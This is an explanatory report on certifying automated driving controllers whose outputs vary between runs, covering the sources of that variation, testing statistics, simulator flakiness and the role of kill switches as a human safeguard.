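# Certifying AI driving controllers whose outputs vary, and the kill switch as a safeguard

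## What the controller does, what certification asks, and what a kill switch is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving of a road vehicle within stated conditions. Those conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather that engineers designed the system for, are its operational design domain. If a company runs driverless taxis in only one city, the domain of its ADS is that city. The driving controller is the part of the ADS that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Developers now build much of it with machine learning, which means they train a program on recorded examples instead of writing all its rules by hand.

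Vehicle certification has long relied on tests that give the same result when repeated. A controller built on machine learning can drive differently in two runs of the same situation, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will drive next time. One response is to fit a kill switch, which lets a person take command from the controller and have the vehicle stopped.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts vehicles into six levels by how much a person still has to do, as Razdan, Malayjerdi and colleagues summarise in a textbook on autonomous systems. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must stay ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its limited area or circumstances, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. The term ADS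 covers Levels 3 to 5.

### One decision, from sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van ahead. In a modular controller, separate pieces of software handle the event in sequence.

Perception software first turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a stationary van and a pedestrian a given distance ahead who is moving left at walking pace. Prediction then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths, each with a probability. Planning compares the manoeuvres open to the car, such as braking in its lane or steering around the pedestrian, and selects a path and a speed. Control converts these into brake pressure and steering angle and keeps correcting both as the car slows.

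*DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Stone, Beeson and colleagues, 2007) describes an early controller of this kind, which the team was building for a race of driverless cars. The car's lidar scanned the surroundings ten times a second; at 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between scans. One subsystem cleaned the sensor data, and a second merged them into a single model of the world. The control software had three layers: a "commander" planned the mission, a "navigator" followed lanes and avoided obstacles, and a "pilot" sent commands to the actuators.

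With a modular design, engineers can look at what passes between the stages. After a collision with a pedestrian, they can check whether the software missed her, misjudged her path or chose a bad manoeuvre. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise traced the crash to a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

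An end-to-end controller is one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to commands. Developers give it many driving examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the driving they want. When the pedestrian steps out, the controller takes in camera images and outputs a path that slows the car. No stage in between has to contain an entry for "pedestrian" with a position and a speed. Some designs do produce a readable list of objects, but the path need not follow from that list in any way an engineer can check. End-to-end and modular controllers also overlap in practice, because many modular controllers use trained networks for perception and prediction and hand-written rules elsewhere.

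Razdan (2025), in *Intersection of Autonomy with Governance*, contrasts conventional code, which is deterministic and which engineers can read and analyse, with machine learning, which is "non-deterministic" and cannot be analysed this way. That is too broad a claim about trained networks, because a network with fixed weights can return identical output when given identical input on suitable hardware and settings. On a road, though, nobody can supply identical input twice. It is therefore more useful to call a controller non-deterministic if it can give different outputs in repeated runs of what the tester regards as the same situation. In IEEE Spectrum, the former NHTSA adviser gives the example of a self-driving car that may drive one way in the morning and quite another way in the evening on the same piece of road, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. The camera images differ,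 but a tester who wrote down "same road, same speed, dry surface" would count the two drives as one situation.

### What certification asks

Certification of a vehicle is a formal statement that it meets a set of written requirements. Countries differ over who makes the statement.

Under type approval, an authority assesses a vehicle type before permitting its sale. The European Union uses this system, as do many other countries that apply vehicle rules agreed at the United Nations. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles, the authority or its appointed test house checks them against the requirements, and the approval then covers every vehicle built to the same design. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA writes those standards, can test cars once they are on the market and can order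 a recall, but it does not approve a model before sale.

Both routes traditionally depend on repeatable tests that directly measure whether a car meets an explicit requirement. Suppose a rule allows a car 70 metres to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road. A test driver brakes from that speed and measures the distance. A second laboratory testing another car of the same type should get nearly the same figure, so a test on a few cars can count as evidence about a hundred thousand.

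The pedestrian behind the van doesn't fit this pattern well. A tester can stage the scene with a dummy, but the car might stop two metres short on the first run, stop half a metre short on the second and swerve on the third. The tester then has no obvious rule for choosing among the results. It is also hard to decide what to require, since "drive safely past parked vans" is not a measurable standard.

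Makers can instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They then have to persuade a reviewer rather than pass fixed tests. Razdan doubts that this solves the problem. He argues that under nearly all current standards and rules, the developer makes an argument and then either self-certifies or seeks approval. The developer still has no settled method for validating a learned component, and the regulator has no way to judge whether the evidence is complete.

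### Four things called a kill switch

People use the name for at least four arrangements, and they do different jobs.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | Anyone within reach of it, inside or outside the vehicle | It stops, and stays stopped until someone resets the button |
| Driver's override | The person in the driving seat, with the pedals or the steering wheel | The person is now driving; the vehicle stops only if he or she brakes |
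| Remote stop command | Someone outside the vehicle, over a data link | It stops, provided the message arrives |
| Fleet grounding order | An authority or the company that runs the fleet | Every vehicle in the fleet stops, or does not set out again |

The button and the remote command are kill switches in the strict sense. An override is one only when the driver uses it to stop the car, not when the driver takes over from the controller and keeps driving. A grounding order is a decision about a fleet that someone still has to carry out, either by sending a stop command to each car or by keeping the cars in the depot the next morning. An order issued after a crash can prevent the next one, but it comes too late to protect a pedestrian who is already in the road.

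A safety driver or a remote operator may hold the switch. The safety driver sits in the vehicle to watch the ADS and take over or stop it. The remote operator can advise, stop or drive the vehicle over a data link. Some vehicles also carry a runtime monitor, a separate system that checks the controller while it drives and overrides it when the vehicle is about to break a limit. A runtime monitor acts without a person, so it is an alternative to a kill switch rather than a form of one.

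Fallback is a wider term for whatever the vehicle or a person does when the ADS fails or leaves its design conditions. At Level 3, the fallback starts with a request for the driver to take over. At Level 4, the vehicle has to carry out the fallback itself, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder. The risk-reducing stop is the stable stopped state that a fallback is meant to reach. SAE calls it a minimal risk condition, and the term in the UN rules of 2026 is mitigated risk condition. Neither term means that the risk is gone, since a stopped car can still block a junction or an ambulance.

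A fallback and a kill switch can also conflict. A car that can still sense its surroundings and steer can look for a safe place to stop, but if the switch cuts off the controller completely and no second system takes over, the car will most likely stop wherever it is.

### From factory machines to robot races

The kill switch came to driverless vehicles from industrial machinery. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1996) defined the emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces hazards and that a single human action triggers. The familiar form is a button pressed with the palm, but The ANSI Blog, published by the American National Standards Institute, also lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals.

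The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), keeps the definition and specifies what the function must do. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine without impairing other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. The stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Designers must also ensure that a person can decide to press the button without having to consider the consequences. This is a reasonable demand for a conveyor belt, which does no harm by standing still, but it is much harder to meet for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

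Kill switches came into large-scale use on driverless vehicles in three races that the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held between 2004 and 2007. For the first, a desert race with a prize of one million dollars, DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* called for two ways of stopping each vehicle. One was a manual switch on the outside that a person could see and reach from anywhere around the vehicle, and could operate safely even while it moved at walking pace. The other was a wireless unit that DARPA lent to the teams and operated itself during the race.

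The wireless unit had two modes. In the normal mode, the vehicle's own computers stopped it promptly, kept everything powered, and could resume driving when the signal ended. The disable mode was for a vehicle that had been disqualified or had failed to obey the normal signal. It shut down the engine and as many other systems as necessary, and DARPA preferred that it latch so that nobody could undo it by radio. The difference matters for any later kill switch because the normal mode depends on the onboard computers working.

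According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), officials tested the robots' stop systems on a qualifying course, and a DARPA control vehicle accompanied each robot during the race. The best robot covered 7.4 of the 142 miles. Officials paused another robot at mile 6 to let a recovery truck pass, and when the robot restarted, a football-sized rock kept it from moving.

The second race was far more successful, with five vehicles finishing a 132-mile course. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it tracked each vehicle in real time, that a crew followed in a control vehicle, and that either the crew or the command centre could stop a robot when they saw danger developing. TerraMax, a large truck, had to halt at sunset, about 80 miles in, for the safety of the crew behind it, but later completed the route.

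For the Urban Challenge of November 2007, DARPA put eleven robots on the streets of a former air base with thirty cars driven by professionals. According to DARPA, a chase vehicle with an emergency stop control followed each robot, and staff in the command centre could also stop the whole course at once, much like the later fleet-wide stop. They halted TerraMax, which was back for another attempt, moments before it would have driven into a building. AutomationDirect's *Team Mojavaton Tackles DARPA's Latest Urban Challenge* (2007) explains that the organisers allowed only two outside controls, a pause signal and an emergency stop signal.

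Some teams did more than wire a radio receiver to a computer. The emergency stop that Stone and colleagues described contained no software, so no programming error could affect it, and it would work even if the vehicle lost power. The 2020 rules of IGVC, a student competition, also require emergency stops that are "hardware based and not controlled through software", and have judges hold the wireless one.

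### The proposal

In its desert races, DARPA came close to certifying the vehicles' stop systems instead of their driving controllers. Its 2004 rules stated that the agency "makes no representation as to the safety of any Vehicle", but each team had to demonstrate that its manual and wireless stops worked before it could start. Inspectors also checked the driving on a short course with minor obstacles, but nobody claimed that this showed how a robot would behave across a desert. Applied to public roads, this becomes a general proposal to certify the means of stopping a controller when nobody can certify the controller itself.

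A kill switch is attractive because certification handles stopping requirements well. Testers can press the button at a given speed, measure the stopping distance, and repeat the test. If the switch bypasses the controller, variation in the controller's driving does not affect the test. An authority could then accept a controller it does not fully understand, on the grounds that a person can always end the drive.

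However, DARPA had advantages that a road authority would not have. Its robots carried no passengers. The agency meant to keep other traffic off the desert route, and in 2007 the drivers who shared the streets with the robots had safety cages in their cars. A crew also followed each robot, and needing one would make a commercial driverless taxi pointless. The races show that officials can stop experimental vehicles in those conditions, but they give much less reason to think that being able to stop an unproven controller makes it safe enough among pedestrians.

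The older industrial practice conflicts with this proposal. ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". The standard is for machinery and does not govern the approval of cars, but the same reasoning applies to them. A button does nothing until somebody presses it, and by then the hazard has usually begun. For the proposal to work on the road, the person must notice the danger and act in time, the switch must work whatever the controller is doing, and the stopped car must be less dangerous than the moving one. Testing the button on a track can establish only that the switch works.

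## Why the same situation can produce different driving

There would be less need for a kill switch if a controller that passed a test always drove the same way afterwards. Runs differ for several unrelated reasons. Some come from the controller's design and its computer, and engineers can remove most of those if they accept somewhat slower computation. Others come from the sensors and the road, and engineers can only reduce their effect. The example is again the car that approaches a parked van at 50 km/h as a pedestrian steps out.

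### Random draws in the planner

Some designers choose a planning method whose output varies. A generative planner is a trained network that produces one of many plausible paths, much as an image generator produces one of many plausible pictures, so its next path may be different. One type is the diffusion model, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes the general method. During training, developers add random noise to examples step by step, and the network learns to undo it. The network can then turn pure noise into a realistic output, which in a planner is a path. Depending on the noise, the control software may receive and follow a path that brakes behind the van or one that swings out around the pedestrian.

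Developers accept this variation because people don't all drive the same way in the same place. If half the drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that had learned the average would steer straight into the obstacle. Random draws let the planner pick one side.

A computer normally generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Engineers can fix the seed to get the same noise on every run, but the output may still vary. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi et al., 2026) tested six image generators with the same prompt and the same seed. Repeating a run exactly gave an image identical to the last bit, but generating the image in a batch with others instead of alone usually changed it. For one model, batching lowered the similarity to the original to 0.58, where 1 means identical, while another model gave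 identical images in two of the three number formats tested. Switching to a different graphics processor had an effect of about the same size. The study tested image generators, not driving networks, but driving networks often run on the same kind of processor, so they are open to the same effect.

### Sums that depend on their order

The images changed because of rounding when computers add. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round off the rest after every operation.

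Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, but the order of addition can still change the last digit.

A neural network's calculations are largely long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum into parts, works on them at the same time and then combines the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes two ways the order of addition can change. Usually the software picks the order by a fixed rule that depends on the size of the calculation, the hardware and the version of the software library, so the same job always gives the same answer. With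 atomic additions, each part of the processor adds its result to the total as soon as it finishes. Which part finishes first depends on things like memory traffic and temperature, so the order is effectively random.

Cankaya ran language models on several Nvidia processors. The results were bit-for-bit identical as long as the processor model, software, number format and batch size stayed the same. The only true randomness in these experiments came from atomic additions, which occurred only in certain routines for compressed models.

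Batch sizes can change in a car too. If the prediction software handles all nearby road users together, a cyclist who appears across the street makes the batch larger. This may change the last digits of the estimate for the pedestrian, although she has done nothing different. The change usually has no visible effect on the driving, but it matters when two options are almost equal. If the car brakes once the estimated chance that she will step out reaches 0.5, a shift from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999 is enough to leave the brakes off until the next estimate arrives.

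Engineers can remove nearly all of this variation. They can keep to one processor model, freeze the software libraries, pad every batch to the same size and avoid atomic additions. They can also use routines that give the same answer at any batch size. Cankaya reports that one set of these routines for language models reduced the processor's throughput by about 20 per cent, while the AI company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own. A car's computer has to respond within a fixed time, so a 20 per cent loss could mean a smaller network or a slower reaction.

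### Messages that arrive late

Driving software usually consists of separate programs that run at the same time and send each other messages. Suppose the perception program publishes a new list of objects ten times a second, and the planner uses the latest list available. If the first list to include a pedestrian arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the old list without her. It doesn't account for her until a tenth of a second later, when a car moving at 50 km/h has travelled another 1.4 metres.

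*Getting to trust AI*, Flaherty's trade article on certifying uncrewed vehicles, lists several ordinary reasons why computing times vary on graphics processors. The chips adjust their voltage and clock speed as they warm up, may repeat failed operations, and route data around regions that the maker has switched off. Two chips sold as the same product can therefore take different times to do the same job, even if their answers match bit for bit.

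The same situation can produce different driving even without machine learning. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, simulated a driverless race car on the Monza circuit with a conventional controller, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to work out the steering and acceleration. They ran the same lap 30 times with identical settings and no sensor noise, and the car's largest sideways error still differed from run to run. They give two causes: the programs run in parallel without a common clock, and the solver can return different answers.

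*Simulation to Reality* (2025), which reviews test facilities for automated vehicles, describes two remedies. The first, logical execution time, has each program read its inputs at one fixed time and release its results at another. This makes the timing repeatable but slows the system down, because results that are ready early have to wait. The second, a coordination language called Lingua Franca, makes programs handle messages in a set order. Researchers have tried it on software based on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Both remedies depend on every program meeting its deadline.

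### Sensor noise and starting positions

No camera delivers exactly the same image twice, because the amount of light that reaches each pixel fluctuates. A lidar's distance readings also carry small errors, and a test driver can't start every run from exactly the same spot at exactly the same speed. The controller therefore receives slightly different inputs each time. Its estimate of the distance to the pedestrian may be a few centimetres out, or it may recognise her one image later.

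Better sensors and averaging over several images both reduce the noise, although averaging delays recognition. In the race car simulations, Sagmeister and colleagues cut the spread of the results by a factor of 2.8 when they left out the artificial sensor noise, but a car on a real road always has some sensor noise. Simulators can also add their own variation. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, move at random even with the same seed.

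### Updates and retraining

The software may change between two runs a month apart. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites measurements in which new versions of Nvidia's software libraries changed a network's accuracy on the same hardware. Cankaya found that, with the same weights, major library updates shifted the values inside language models by 1 to 5 per cent, far more than a rounding difference in the seventh digit.

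Retraining changes the network's weights. Summers and Dinneen, cited by Conde and colleagues, showed that changing one bit in a network's initial weights can lead to a vastly different final model. Two controllers trained on the same recordings may therefore do equally well on average and still treat the pedestrian differently. Engineers can make a training run repeatable, but they usually retrain a controller to change how it drives. They can, however, freeze each version and treat the next one as a different controller.

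### How a tenth of a second grows

A car's movements change what its sensors pick up next, and this feedback can shrink or enlarge a difference between two runs. In ordinary lane keeping, it shrinks differences. If one run starts five centimetres further left than another, the controller steers back towards the middle of the lane, and the two runs soon look the same. But when the controller is close to a decision, a small difference can grow.

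Suppose the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead when the car could first brake, and that the car slows at a constant 7 metres per second squared. If it starts at speed v₀ and brakes at rate b, its speed v after x metres is given by v² = v₀² − 2bx. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it needs 13.8 metres to stop. Now suppose that a late message, or an estimate just under the limit, delays the braking decision.

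| Delay before braking | Distance left to the pedestrian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 m | The car stops 1.2 m short |
| 0.1 s | 13.6 m | It hits her at 5.5 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 12.2 m | It hits her at 17 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 10.8 m | It hits her at 23 km/h |

The table assumes that the car only brakes, but a real planner recalculates many times a second. With 13.6 metres left after the delay, the car can no longer stop in its lane, so a swerve may now score better than braking. The swerve takes the car into the next lane, where a cyclist brakes and an oncoming driver pulls over, and the planner has to respond to both. An initial difference in the seventh digit of one estimate may therefore be enough for one run to end in a stop and the other in the wrong lane.

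### Eight autopilots, restarted halfway

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tests eight openly available autopilots for a property it calls determinacy. An autopilot is determinate if it completes a manoeuvre the same way whether it drives the manoeuvre from the beginning or starts partway through. Four of the eight are modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four are end-to-end (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

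In the braking test, a car brakes for a stationary obstacle from 30 metres per second (108 km/h), passing through 27.5 (99 km/h) as it slows. The testers then start a new run at 27.5 and measure the distance the car needs to stop. A determinate autopilot would need exactly the same distance as it did from that speed in the first run. Of the eight autopilots tested, only LGSVL passed. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more when it started at 27.5 than when it had slowed to that speed from 30, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more.

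All eight failed the same kind of test for acceleration. In one run, the Carla autopilot approached a junction at 5 metres per second while another car was coming along the main road. The autopilot accelerated, and after 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second, with the other car 20.75 metres from the crossing point. It then crossed in front of the other car and braked behind a stationary vehicle on the far side. When the researchers started a new run from the exact state at 2.7 metres, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two cars collided.

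Li and colleagues stress that determinacy is not the same as determinism. They compare two different starting points, so an autopilot could give identical results in every repeat from the same starting point and still fail. The experiment is therefore no evidence of randomness, but it shows a problem that looks much the same to a tester. The tester records a speed and a distance and gets two different outcomes, because the outcome also depends on something they did not record.

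In the braking tests, the missing item may be the state of the brakes. A car that has been slowing from 108 km/h already has its brakes on, while a car starting a new run must first detect the obstacle and build up brake pressure. A car at 99 km/h travels 26 metres in a little under one second, so a delay of that length would be enough to explain Apollo's result. If so, any real car would show some of the effect, but it would still mislead a tester who had watched the whole manoeuvre succeed and counted every state along the way as passed. Li and colleagues conclude that, without determinacy, even braking for an obstacle might take infinitely many tests to verify.

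Their remedy is to build each manoeuvre by repeatedly applying one rule that gives the car's next state from its present state and surroundings. How the car reached its present state then makes no difference. Braking at a constant rate works this way. At 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop. After 12 metres, it has slowed to about 27.5 metres per second and needs about 63 more metres to stop, the same as a car that starts braking at that speed.

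This is sensible advice for hand-written braking and acceleration, but it doesn't address sensor noise, since a fixed rule still produces a different output when the estimate of the current state changes. Li and colleagues also want autopilots to be rational, meaning that one that passes a hard test should also pass easier versions of it. Five of the eight were not, including all four end-to-end systems, and the researchers find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this property by design in an end-to-end system.

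### The frozen network

Some engineers argue that a learned controller is deterministic. Flaherty presents their argument by citing the US Federal Aviation Administration, which classes such a network as "machine-learned, not machine learning". Its weights stay fixed after training and testing, so it doesn't learn on the road, and the same input always gives the same output.

The argument is largely right about the network, provided that the hardware, software and batch stay the same and nobody uses atomic additions. Cankaya's repeated runs and the exact replays by Conde and colleagues both support it under those conditions. This means that if a company records the sensor data, the seeds and the order of the messages, its engineers can rerun a decision after a crash and get the same output, which they couldn't do with a human driver.

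A car may drive differently in the same situation because its cameras never supply exactly the same input twice on a road. The rest of the vehicle's software also affects what reaches the neural network and when. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot steered by a neural network. Identical test inputs could lead to different outcomes, which they traced mainly to the platform, including image processing, fluctuating computing times and message delays, and not to the controller. Their second system, a program that assigns lifts to waiting passengers, ran in a deterministic simulator, but the program itself uses a randomised search algorithm, so the same passengers could be assigned different lifts.

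### Opacity, sensitivity and the open road

People often confuse non-determinism with three other difficulties. The first is opacity, meaning that engineers cannot tell from a network's weights why it produced a given output. A frozen network is opaque but can still give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and a ten-line program that picks a lane at random is non-deterministic even though it is easy to read.

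A controller is sensitive if a slight change in its input can change how it drives. Li and colleagues give an example from LMDrive, which merged in front of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should not have mattered. If LMDrive does this every time, it is sensitive but not random. On the road the two problems combine, because sensor noise can make a sensitive controller drive differently in the same situation. This is worse because the controller is opaque, so engineers cannot list in advance the situations where it will happen.

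Developers also cannot foresee every situation a car will meet. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by engineers from a German university and several companies, argues that people blame AI for many problems that come from these unforeseen situations. It replies in part to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the standard engineering process in which every requirement has a matching test. The paper argues that the open road breaks this process too, whatever kind of software drives the car.

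In one worked example, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the car is driving too fast to stop because nobody specified that an area hidden from the sensors may contain a person. A hand-written controller built to the same specification would also hit her, perhaps in every run, so the mistake has nothing to do with AI. The type of software matters only when engineers correct the mistake. In a learned controller, for instance, the training data would have to include labelled hidden areas.

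Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI, namely opacity, strong reactions to slight changes in the input, and doubt about whether the training data are sufficient. Their example is hypothetical and they measure nothing, so an authority cannot learn from the paper how much of the difficulty would disappear if a maker went back to conventional code. The Monza simulations suggest that some run-to-run variation would remain, since that controller used no machine learning and its laps still differed.

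## What testing and proof can show about a controller that varies

One run of a test proves little, and a few more runs can still miss a rare failure. If a controller hits the pedestrian who steps out from behind the parked van once in every 200 runs on average, a tester who stages the scene ten times will most likely see ten passes.

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the chance that the controller fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/200 and n = 10, this is 0.995^10 = 0.951. A controller that hits a pedestrian in one run out of 200 therefore gets through ten runs without a failure about 95 per cent of the time.

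To find a more convincing number of runs, the tester asks how long the series must be before a controller this bad has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

0.995^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

After 598 runs without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the controller's failure rate is below 1 in 200. This means that a controller with a failure rate of 1 in 200 or worse would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. The probability that the tested controller's rate is below 1 in 200 also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. For a small failure rate p, the tester needs about 3/p runs without a failure to state with the same confidence that the rate is below p.

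At five minutes a run on a test track, 598 runs take about 50 hours, and that covers only one scene. A rate of 1 in 200 is also far too high, because a fleet that met this scene a thousand times a day would hit about five pedestrians a day. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

Requiring a perfect record can also reject good controllers. One that fails once in 1,000 runs, five times better than required, still has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 598. An authority can get the same confidence while tolerating some failures, for example by allowing at most one in 947 runs. It must fix the number of runs in advance, because a maker who can keep adding runs until the result passes no longer has 95 per cent confidence. Statistical criteria of this kind are a workable way to test a controller that varies,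 but the authority has to state how often a car may hit the pedestrian, which the old pass-or-fail test never required.

### When repeated runs count as separate evidence

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of "flaky" test, meaning a test that can both pass and fail on the same program. In the first kind, the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so ordinary statistics apply. In the second, the program or its surroundings carry something over from one run to the next, so ordinary statistics don't apply. The paper recommends restarting every run from exactly the same state.

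During an afternoon of track testing, brakes and processors warm up and the sun moves. If a tester makes all 598 runs on one dry afternoon, the results show how the controller drives on dry afternoons with the sun in similar positions. Fixing the random seed, a standard way to handle non-determinism, can mislead in the same way. It helps engineers find faults by letting them repeat a run, but if everything else is fixed too, 598 runs with one seed are all the same run. To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs to use a different seed for each run and record them all.

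The test scene also has to vary. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) explains that the German research project Pegasus describes each test scenario in three forms. The first uses ordinary words, the second gives a range for each relevant variable, and the third fixes every value. A tester can draw a speed, a step-out distance and a light level from the ranges for each run. The result is an average failure rate over those ranges, which is only as reliable as the ranges are close to conditions on real streets. The average can also hide a combination of conditions, such as low sun and a short distance, in which the car fails every time.

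### Deciding what counts as a pass

The calculation also depends on someone being able to sort the runs into passes and failures. A collision is clearly a failure, but a stop half a metre short or a swerve across the centre line may be reasonable or reckless depending on the street.

Testers usually deal with this by setting limits instead of prescribing a manoeuvre. They might require the car to keep a gap of at least one metre, not to cross a solid line and not to brake so hard that the car behind cannot stop. Any path inside the limits passes, so the failure rate depends on where the limits are set. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1 and 5 per cent of its simulated tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. They discarded those tests. They also warn that developers often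 rely on experts to judge the outcomes, which can be subjective.

Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir point out that a scenario test has limited value unless the tester can check that the car obeyed traffic law and the accepted codes of driving, as well as that it avoided the collision. Those codes contain words like "reasonable" and "due care", which a program cannot measure until somebody replaces them with numbers. Two competent engineers may choose different numbers and reach opposite verdicts on the same 598 runs.

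### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

Only simulators can produce millions of runs, so their repeatability matters a great deal. Many use game engines, which programmers write mainly for speed and image quality. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) warned that these engines are seldom deterministic. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky results were common in five test set-ups on two simulators.

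The most detailed measurements come from Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, with the end-to-end controller TransFuser++ driving the car. Results differed between runs in 96 scenarios, or 43.6 per cent. In the simulator MetaDrive, with simpler scenes and a different controller, results differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

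The 43.6 per cent figure counts a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs. A scenario qualified even if the only change was that the car drove too slowly twice in one run and three times in the next. Violations of the rule against driving much slower than the surrounding traffic varied most, followed by collisions with other vehicles. Collisions with pedestrians hardly varied. An authority therefore can't conclude from the figure that nearly half of all simulated crashes happen in some runs but not in others.

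Osikowicz and colleagues also checked when two runs first diverged. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, they diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, before the car had done anything of interest. The researchers attribute this mainly to how the simulator sets up each scene, which suggests that better simulator engineering could remove much of the problem. In one motorway scene, a car in the next lane sometimes accelerated ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash. In other runs it was still behind the tested car when it cut in, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to recover and finish. A tester who saw only one run would have blamed or credited the controller for the behaviour of the simulated traffic.

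One remedy is to use two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for scenes that cause failures of similar severity in both. These failures are less likely to be quirks of one simulator, but the method can discard a real fault that only the more realistic simulator reveals.

### Reproducing a failure and checking a repair

Engineers who find a crash want to reproduce it so that they can trace the cause and later confirm the repair. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often simulated crashes recur with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Of 6,158 simulated scenarios, 658 ended in a collision, and the researchers ran each of those nine more times. Each round of repeats reproduced between 86 and 91 per cent of the collisions, but only 471 (72 per cent) happened every time.

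In one of their examples, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. Suppose an engineer changes the software and runs the scene once more without a crash. Even if the change did nothing, there was an 80 per cent chance of that result. The engineer needs 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of an ineffective change producing them drops below 5 per cent (0.8^14 = 0.044). For a fault that shows up once in 200 runs, the number needed is again 598.

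The same difficulty affects regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after an update to check that nothing has become worse. When a controller's outputs vary, a changed result may come from that variation rather than the update, so engineers have to compare the failure rates of the two versions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an update has doubled the rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they need roughly 4,700 runs of each version.

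Huai and colleagues avoid this problem for one part of the software, Apollo's planner, which they found always gives the same output for the same messages. Their tool records the messages between the parts of the software, works out which ones the planner used for each decision, and feeds them to the planner again. It exactly reproduced 224,888 planned paths, whereas simply rerunning the scenarios reproduced about 1,100 on average. It also recovered the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions.

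This is a real advance for finding faults and for regression tests, but a replay reproduces a single decision, not the rest of the drive. If a repaired planner chooses another path, the car would soon be in a different place, and the recorded messages would no longer match what its sensors would detect. The method also requires a planner without random draws and a clear boundary at which to record, and an end-to-end controller may have neither.

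### An early account, ten years on

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, names five problem areas, including non-deterministic algorithms and algorithms that learn from examples. Its example of a non-deterministic algorithm is a planner that generates random candidate paths and picks the best. Testers struggle to get such a planner into the rare situation they want to examine, and they have no single correct output to compare its results with. In a learned algorithm, training data take the place of written requirements, so the algorithm may not have learned a rare case that is missing from the data, and engineers cannot find the gap by reading the code.

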